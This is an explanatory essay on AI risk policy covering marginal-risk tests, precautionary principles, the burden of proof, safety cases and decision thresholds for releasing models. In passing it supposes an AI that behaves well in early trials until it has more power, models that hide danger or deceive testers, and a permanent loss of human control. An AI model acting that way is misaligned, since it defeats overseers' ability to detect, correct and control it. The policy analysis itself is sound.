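Some of that evidence would concern marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people already face. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a test for models with published weights. An analyst first names a specific threat and who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst then gives evidence that the model adds to that risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Under this test, showing that a chatbot can give accurate facts about a dangerous virus doesn't show added risk if the same facts are on the web.

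They applied the test to seven studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show added risk. Their own analysis found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already done clear harm. They rated the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at it with an open model. In February 2024 they assumed that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved, but by 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were writing that AI might upset that balance.

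People often use the test to put the burden of proof on critics, though it doesn't have to work that way. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". Under that rule, the model stays on the market while the study of its risks is incomplete, and the people who have to complete the study may lack the developer's data. A government could instead use the test to require the developer to show that the added risk is low. The 2025 proposals are closer to this approach, since they call for developers to measure risks before release.

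The result also depends on what the model is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use inconsistent baselines, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about comparing each model with the most dangerous ones already available. If each release adds 5% to the previous level of risk, ten releases raise the total by 63%, though each increase looks small. Some companies' policies let them weaken safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls considering marginal risk generally sensible but objects to this use of it. A company can misjudge its competitor's safeguards, and some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users.

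A reader's reply to a blog post called *Marginal Risk is BS* contains a more extreme example. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The risk of extinction is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. The third could truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk.

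A fixed baseline from before modern AI would reveal the accumulated risk, and a limit on the total would stop it from growing indefinitely. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the marginal test and recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier. Because users can later retrain an open model and weaken its protections, it also recommends deciding in advance what should prompt a new evaluation after release.

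### Harm that people can recover from

Learning from failures in use, like adapting in small steps, works only if the early failures are mild enough to survive and noticeable enough to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI failures to meet these conditions, because organisations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. An AI that behaved well until it had more power could pass these early trials, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

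The other arguments don't depend on harm being recoverable. However large the danger is, delay withholds benefits and bad rules can last, although a large enough danger would outweigh both concerns. The criticism of forecasts applies most strongly to forecasts of extinction, but it gives no reason to think extinction is unlikely. A marginal-risk comparison can be accurate for a harm of any size, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is tolerable.

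Narayanan and Kapoor make some allowance for being wrong. Most of the defences they recommend would help however AI develops. They acknowledge that promoting open models is an exception, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still promote them cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI's trajectory changes. But changing course would affect only later releases, not models already published.

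## The case for requiring developers to show safety first

People who want developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it usually start from the fact that nobody can recall a published model and that some harms are just as permanent. Their argument is older than AI and comes mostly from environmental policy. For example, regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection. By the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

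Cases like this led to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that all call for action against serious harm before the science is settled. Only some of them put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who has to supply it.

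About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible threats. They also put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the weak version a truism, though a useful one, because people sometimes demand certainty. He cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. OpenAI's 2025 statement satisfies the weak version, at least on paper, since the company promises to act before risks fully materialise. Brundage feared that OpenAI would wait for "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", which would violate the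 weak version. But the weak version doesn't require OpenAI to prove its models safe; that duty would have to come from a stronger version, like Wingspread.

A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers doesn't have to ban unproven models. Sunstein reproduces a list of precautionary rules by another law professor, Richard Stewart, and two of them put the burden on the proponent. Under one, a company whose activity might cause substantial harm must use the best available safety technology unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk. Under the other, it must stop the activity unless it can show the same thing. The burden and standard of proof are the same, and the rules differ only in what the company must do if it can't meet them. An AI company could release an unproven model with the best available safeguards under the first rule, but not under the second.

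One reason to put the burden on the proponent is that they know more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. When New Zealand asked the court in 1995 to resume its case over nuclear tests, Weeramantry wrote that the party causing a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. His opinion was a dissent and not binding, but the reasoning fits AI well because outsiders usually can't examine a model before release, let alone the data and decisions that went into it.

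The burden of proof also affects whether companies study the risks of their products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports an argument by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri that a company has a reason to study its product if it must show safety, but may prefer not to if it can sell the product until someone else proves harm. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that regulators would need some evidence of serious danger before stepping in and companies would have to supply information to get approval.

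### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a much narrower version in 2006. It relies on a decision rule called maximin, under which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Gardiner's example, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will get you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option looks wiser.

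As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. It prefers a choice between payoffs of 7 and 6 to a choice between 15 and 5, however unlikely the 5 is. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
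4. The feared outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Advanced AI comes close to meeting the first condition. In the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a high estimate of extinction risk was at least 100 times a low one. But this disagreement doesn't amount to total ignorance. Someone confident that the probability is between 0.1% and 10% can calculate that the low end means eight million expected deaths, and doesn't need maximin to take that seriously.

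The fourth condition is less disputed in principle than in its application to AI. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that all scholars of precaution seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that AI takeover is one, since they expect developers to detect and fix deception. But *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is therefore awkward for those companies to call the danger far-fetched, though the signatures don't prove that it is real.

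Extinction is clearly unacceptable, so the third condition seems easy to meet, but the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, which is harder. A pause by one company guarantees very little if a competitor builds the same system a few months later. A worldwide agreement might guarantee an acceptable outcome if countries kept to it.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. People who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains, especially patients who will die without a new drug. How much anyone gives up depends on the precaution. Delaying one model by a few months gives up relatively little if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, most of the benefits will take decades to arrive. Opponents of superintelligence also argue that narrower AI tools can provide most of what people want without the danger. If they are right, Gardiner's rule supports holding back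 superintelligence much more clearly than holding back an ordinary chatbot.

Gardiner's examples give some reason for caution about using the rule. He thought a reasonable case could be made for applying it to genetically modified crops, which people have since eaten for decades without the feared catastrophe. The philosopher Daniel Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the rule's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer, and that the rule offers little guidance when one of those conditions isn't met. With AI, people mostly disagree about cases in which the gains do matter.

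### When delay is dangerous too

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation of any plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it gives people no guidance, rather than that it makes them too careful. He argues that because regulation also creates risks, the principle forbids both acting and not acting.

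Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear answers only because people look at one danger and overlook the rest. Lengthy drug testing, for example, delays good drugs as well as bad ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can make local supplies so expensive that people dig private wells, which may contain even more arsenic.

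Releasing AI models and withholding them both carry many dangers. A model that stays on the developer's computers can't help anyone find medicines or repair software, and a careful developer that stops may leave the lead to a careless one. OpenAI also argues that deployment helps safety.

A common reply is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. Steel doesn't think this is enough. However much evidence a rule requires before it applies, there may be just as much evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm, and then the contradiction returns.

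Steel's own solution is to make each version of the principle specify three things: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution to take. Each version must pass two tests. Consistency rules out a precaution if the same version also recommends against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the remaining precautions. Steel uses these tests to give a definite meaning to proportionality, the idea that stronger precautions need more plausible or more severe threats.

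Suppose a rule holds back any AI model if there is some scientific evidence that releasing it could kill a thousand people. If there is equally good evidence that delaying the model for a year would kill a thousand people, because it is good at finding medicines, the rule also recommends against the delay and fails the consistency test. If the harm is instead a permanent loss of human control over AI, the rule can recommend delay without contradicting itself, because a year without a new medicine doesn't cause that harm. It would fail again if there were comparable evidence that the delay would let a more reckless developer take the lead. Even if the rule passes the consistency test, the efficiency test may favour a less burdensome measure than delay, such as giving the model only to monitored users.

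This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but applying the rule requires comparing the evidence on both sides, so supporters of precaution have to argue about the dangers of delay. The rule will also exclude some precautions. Steel says the principle may be unable to justify pre-emptive war, for example, and a worldwide AI ban that relied on military threats would face the same problem.

### Two standards for AI

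*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 paper in *Science*, applies the burden of proof directly to AI. In it, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and their colleagues argue that developers of the most capable systems should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They reason that tests can easily miss problems, so nobody should assume a powerful system is safe just because it hasn't been proven unsafe. Governments would set the limits, have experts check the developers' arguments, and hold developers liable if their safety claims turned out to be false.

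That is a lower standard than the MIRI essay's, whose author wants companies to show that they won't cause extinction. It is also fairly conventional. *Affirmative safety* notes that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, manufacturers already have to show that they keep risks below an acceptable level.

The Future of Life Institute set a much higher standard on 22 October 2025, when it launched a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the call's supporters. The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

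A developer with a good enough argument can satisfy the authorities by itself under the *Science* proposal, but under the call it has to wait until scientists in general agree, however good its own evidence is. The call also covers building a system as well as releasing it. It doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or who must do the research that could produce one. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and a developer may not know before training a model whether it will meet that definition.

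Requiring public buy-in is closer to requiring consent than to requiring evidence that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have to justify restrictions to people who reasonably reject the beliefs behind them. Supporters of the call could answer that developers owe a justification to people who would be exposed to the risk without having agreed to it. Some philosophers defend precaution in a similar way, on the principle that governments may limit freedom to prevent harm to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a more severe harm can justify restrictions at a lower probability.

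The institute released a US poll with the call. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute campaigns for regulation, which is a reason for some caution about how it chose and worded the questions.

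Even the signatories describe the standard differently. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, told the institute that the call is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The call's wording is stricter, since a developer with adequate measures would still have to wait if the public objected. Bengio, who also signed, wants scientists to work out how to build systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". That standard is one few technologies could meet, and it goes far beyond the acceptable limits he and his co-authors asked for in *Science*. The difference makes some sense if superintelligence is far more dangerous than earlier models.

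### How a safety case works

Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers meet their burden of proof with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Other industries took it up after a series of accidents made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough.

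*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how this requirement could work for the most capable AI models. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer looks for weaknesses in it, and a regulator or the company's board decides whether to go ahead. All of them start by assuming that the system is unsafe and change their minds only if the safety case convinces them.

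Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair the appointment software at one hospital. The company claims that the agent will cause fewer than one outage of over an hour every ten years. It argues that the agent can't reach the hospital's other systems, that a technician approves every change, and that staff can undo any change within ten minutes. For evidence, it hires hackers to try to get the agent into other systems, replays 2,000 past repairs on a copy of the software, and times the staff as they practise undoing changes.

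The reviewer accepts that the agent can't reach other systems but challenges the rest. During the trial, the technician approved most changes within five seconds, too quickly to have read them. The replay included no repairs that deleted records, and staff can't undo deletions. So the company bars the agent from deleting anything, requires the technician to write down a reason for each approval, and repeats the trial. The agent stays off until the reviewer accepts the new results. Even then, the safety case covers only this version of the agent at this hospital.

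A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to cover, because millions of people can use it for almost anything. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer claims that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. No test could measure such a small chance directly, so the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause that much harm even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests, outsiders' attempts to make the model misbehave, and experts' judgments about which capabilities would be dangerous. The developer also leaves a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and has to write a new safety case once that margin runs out. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim such an argument would be good enough.

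To complete a safety case, a company has to show that it followed its own policy and also defend the policy itself. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain why models below the "High" threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* are safe enough to release.

### Borrowing the name without the method

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that work on frontier AI has left out much of what makes the method useful. They are researchers at the University of York, where Ibrahim Habli specialises in safety-critical systems.

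Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and consider whether to release it. In the influential *Safety Cases* (2024), for example, Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions, though they add that developers could adapt the approach to training. When the safety case starts with a finished model, the usual argument is that the model is safe because testers haven't found anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because planes don't crash during tests. An AI developer might similarly have to defend its choice of training data, or its decision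 to build a model whose reasoning people can't follow.

If developers only have to make a safety case from release onward, they bear no burden of proof while they train the model or use it internally. A safety case at release may come too late if the danger is that a model escapes human control.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published template uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. Much of the research covers only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves it unclear whether a model with a badly specified goal counts as hazardous before it can do harm on that scale. Carmakers and offshore energy companies can base their safety requirements on detailed standards or regulations,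 but AI developers have nothing comparable.

The result may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A person whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

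Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases, not an addition. That history doesn't settle whether risk cases would be useful for AI. The company may employ nearly everyone who knows enough to write the safety case, so it could be valuable to have someone with access to the same evidence argue the opposite side.

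The York critique is better evidence of what AI safety cases lack than of how well a fuller version would work. Its example is an outline that draws on published research, not a safety case for a real model. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in those industries, though most practitioners consider them effective.

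### Can anyone prove safety?

Developers who must show safety first have to show it up to some threshold, as a drug company does. The one-in-ten-million figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is such a threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that a reversed burden of proof must require absolute certainty. People often object that nobody can prove a technology safe, and they are right about some versions of the precautionary principle. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that, if a risk of significant damage is uncertain, people should prevent the activity until science shows "that the damage will not occur", which is a test no technology could pass.

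Safety engineers also accept that some risk will remain. In Britain they aim to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that an operator can stop when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this standard would help with existential catastrophe, where even a negligible chance seems to carry infinite weight. It is hard to see how, because if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate, and the operator can never stop unless someone chooses a limit.

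The objection is more serious if developers of the most advanced systems can't meet even a modest standard. Buhl and colleagues, who support safety cases, admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Requiring developers to show safety first would then amount to a ban of unknown length. Many supporters would accept that, because they think a company that can't explain why its system is safe shouldn't build it. Opponents can reply that being unable to show a system is safe isn't evidence that it's dangerous, and that a ban could last for decades while people go without the system's benefits.

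Bengio and colleagues offer a partial solution. It is easier to show that a system is safe if it can't do very much, so the burden is light for weak systems and grows with their capabilities. People who expect AI to remain fairly limited should therefore have less reason to worry about the rule. This approach depends on tests that reliably detect dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI could still object that some evidence comes only from real-world use, which a developer can never obtain if it must show safety before release. The hospital example suggests releasing in stages. A safety case for one hospital requires much less evidence than one for a thousand, and a successful year at the first hospital becomes evidence for the next few. Staged release helps less if the danger appears only in very wide use, or only once a model is capable enough to hide it.

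### Requirements now in force

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require this kind of proof before a company releases a general-purpose AI model. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI among the new requirements the company has to address. The California law makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. California legislators considered a stricter bill in 2024 that called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities.

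The EU code comes closer to a safety case. Companies that sign it agree to decide whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable before putting it on the market, and to send their reasons to the EU's AI Office. But the company makes that decision itself and doesn't have to wait for the office to agree.

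## How the costs of each mistake set the evidence needed

The EU code lets each company decide which risks are acceptable, and therefore how much evidence of danger should stop a release. Courts and drug regulators choose very different standards of proof because they want to avoid different mistakes. A short calculation gives the standard that follows from how bad each mistake would be.

### When a precaution pays

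Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the danger turns out to be real. If the danger is real, it does harm worth L, and the precaution averts a share e of that harm. If the probability of the danger is p, the precaution saves p × e × L on average. It pays when this is more than C, or in other words when

p > C/(eL).

Suppose holding back a model for a few months means a loss of 1 unit, the harm would mean a loss of 1,000, and the delay would avert half of that harm. Holding the model back is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. A developer facing these losses should hold the model back even if it is 99% sure the model is harmless.

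Waiting for 90% confidence in the danger is the right policy only if C/(eL) is 0.9, which means the harm averted (eL) is only about 1.1 times the cost of averting it (C). That might be true of a bug that would annoy customers about as much as a late launch. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm includes thousands of deaths, and if a few months' delay could prevent that, the harm averted is very unlikely to be so close to the cost of the delay.

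A low threshold produces many false alarms. A developer that always acts at exactly 0.2% will find that 499 out of 500 precautions were unnecessary, yet it will break even, spending 500 units to avert 500 units of harm. So a long run of false alarms isn't enough to show that a policy was too cautious. The backlash that Clark worries mistaken warnings will provoke should be counted in C. If lost credibility adds another unit to C for each precaution, the threshold doubles to 0.4%.

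The share e that a delay averts is very small unless somebody uses the time well. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. In a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI's development, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. If the company does safety research first and then resumes development, the chance can fall to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

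That result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the monthly risk near 1% and finish within a year of the full-speed date. In the simpler example above, lowering e from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.2% to 2%.

### How much evidence it takes to reach the threshold

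Bayes' rule shows how new evidence changes a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that the danger is real, given the evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose a developer initially puts the danger at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. The 0.2% threshold is odds of 1 to 499, so the developer needs evidence about twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A single positive result would supply about that much, even from a test most people would call poor, such as one that flags 40% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

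Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, takes evidence that is about 9,000 (9 × 999) times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would suffice only if it wrongly flagged at most one harmless model in 9,000. Positive results from fourteen tests like the poor one would also suffice, but only if the tests were independent, and tests that share a method tend to make the same mistakes.

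Weak evidence can also move the developer back below the threshold. If a reassuring result is half as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, it lowers the probability of danger from 0.2% back to 0.1%, and the developer should release the model. A low standard of proof for precaution therefore does not ban release permanently.

People who agree on how bad each mistake would be and on every test result can still disagree about what to do, because they started from different probabilities of danger. Someone who started at about 0.1% would reach the threshold with evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who started at 0.001% would need evidence about 200 times as likely to reach the same threshold.

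### How sure scientists need to be

Philosophers have made a similar argument about science in general. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered that question.

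Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Scientists can arguably avoid this risk by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to somebody else. Rudner replied that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis. His reply isn't very convincing on its own, since a scientist could report a wide range and explain how uncertain it is.

Douglas has a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists take such risks long before they report anything. Her example is research into whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Animals that receive no dioxin get cancer too, so researchers have to decide how large a difference in cancer rates between dosed and undosed animals counts as real. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers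 make similar choices when they pick a method and classify unclear data, and the officials who read the final result may never learn of these choices.

An AI company's testers must also weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed case when they decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as deception. Outsiders who see only the final count of deceptive answers can't redo it with a different weighting. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI both produces the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient, so its weighting can affect the outcome at both steps.

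By the same argument, if a false alarm is the worse mistake, stronger evidence is needed before anyone acts. In either case, someone can support acting on a danger without believing it is likely. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous expects it to be harmless, but can consistently want the developer to hold it back. It is wrong to call that person an alarmist, because they are supporting a precaution, not predicting harm.

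### The value of keeping a choice open

The reasoning so far applies to a developer that must decide once, with whatever evidence it has. Usually, the developer can also wait and decide when it knows more. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions such as whether to build on wild land worked out the value of being able to wait.

Suppose a planner can build now or next year. From next year on, the building will be worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability, and the planner will know which by then. A planner who waits can build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Building now has an average future value of zero, so this year's profit has to be larger than 5 to justify it. A planner who considered only that average would build now for any profit, however small.

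Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this option value as E[max] − max[E], the expected payoff from choosing after learning more minus the best expected payoff from choosing beforehand. It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. It also doesn't depend on the planner being averse to risk.

The idea comes from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty can reduce the net benefit of an activity that damages the environment, in which case an efficient policy would generally restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their average values make irreversible choices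 too often.

An irreversible choice can still be the right one if its benefits are large enough. Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that the case for doing some of a project is stronger if people can learn about it only by starting it. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But drilling is usually a poor way to learn about environmental damage, which biologists can study without it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the argument for waiting can disappear if an irreversible commitment is the only way to get new information.

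Much of the disagreement about OpenAI's statement is over which of these situations AI resembles. OpenAI treats its models as more like the oil field. The MIRI essayist thinks people already know enough from history and theory to judge the danger without building the most powerful systems.

### When release is the better experiment

A small example shows how much depends on whether people can undo the first harm. A developer has a new model with a 10% chance of being dangerously flawed, and there are two periods in which people could use it. A sound model brings a benefit of 10 in each period that people use it, and a flawed one does harm of 100.

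If the developer releases the model now, any flaw becomes obvious during the first period, and the developer then withdraws the model, which ends the harm. If the developer waits, it tests the model in the laboratory during the first period and releases it in the second if it passes. The tests catch half of all flawed models and never flag a sound one.

- Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
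- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 4.

Put simply, OpenAI argues that release is better because the benefits start sooner and real use exposes flaws that might go unnoticed in the laboratory.

If the harm instead continues in the second period even after the developer withdraws the model, perhaps because other people have copied it, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2, while waiting is still worth 4. Real use is as informative as before, but the developer can no longer do anything useful with the information.

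Less evidence is also needed to justify waiting if the harm is permanent. Waiting is then better when the probability of a flaw is above about 6%, whereas the probability must be above about 17% if withdrawal ends the harm.

The developer could also run a trial with a tenth of the users. Suppose the trial reveals any flaw just as reliably, and the benefits and harm are a tenth as large while it lasts. If the trial reveals no flaw, the developer releases the model to everyone in the second period.

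| Choice | Withdrawal ends the harm | Harm cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 8 | −2 |
| Trial with a tenth of users | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Wait and test in the laboratory | 4 | 4 |

The trial is the best choice in both cases, and if the harm is permanent it is far better than a full release. Even someone who accepts that developers learn most from real use therefore has a reason to start with a trial. The trial works only if a small release does correspondingly small harm. If one copy of the model can do all the damage and the harm is permanent, the trial is worth −10.1, less than a full release.

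Waiting also helps only if the tests can find flaws. If the laboratory tests in the permanent case caught none, waiting would be worth −1, and a developer that couldn't run a trial would do best never to release the model. The OECD similarly treats the chance to learn more as a separate condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

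*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it by then won't be able to switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more optimistic the longer it goes without one.

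If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while nothing happens. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%, and forty would reduce it to about 3%.

The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth slows adoption because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. A short delay also gives up relatively little if most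 of the technology's benefits lie in a much richer future. The slowdown holds when the damage in a disaster exceeds what the technology produces; when the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The 40 and 60 years depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate in a survey of AI experts, to allow for disasters short of extinction. More importantly, they assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which OpenAI denies in its argument for release. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that possibility to future work.

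Their point about companies doesn't depend on that assumption. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Under the basic rule, a developer that would bear a tenth of the harm but the whole loss from delay has a threshold of 2%, compared with 0.2% for society. It could be honest about the evidence and still release models that society would want it to hold back.

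Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm, and the company can't reverse any expansion of the technology. They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as information comes in. This fits a staged release better than a ban or an unrestricted launch. But the regulator still needs its own estimates of the danger and the costs to set the cap.

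### Invented probabilities and tiny chances

Those estimates may be little more than guesses, since Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction forecasts apply to p and the other numbers are hardly more reliable. It may therefore help to work out the threshold first and then check whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of it. If the threshold is 0.2%, someone who thinks the danger is between 1% and 10% doesn't need a more precise estimate, but someone whose range is 0.01% to 10% does. The calculation mainly helps the second person see that the disagreement that matters is whether the danger is above or below 0.2%.

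The estimates also have to be about the decision being made. A forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 covers every developer and every model this century. One company's release may account for a very small part of that risk, and delaying it may avert even less.

A more awkward problem is that the threshold approaches zero as L grows. If the harm is ten billion times the cost of the precaution, and the precaution would avert half of it, a probability of one in five billion is enough to justify the precaution. Anyone could then win an argument for a precaution by describing a big enough catastrophe. If L is infinite, every precaution with any chance of helping is justified, whatever its cost.

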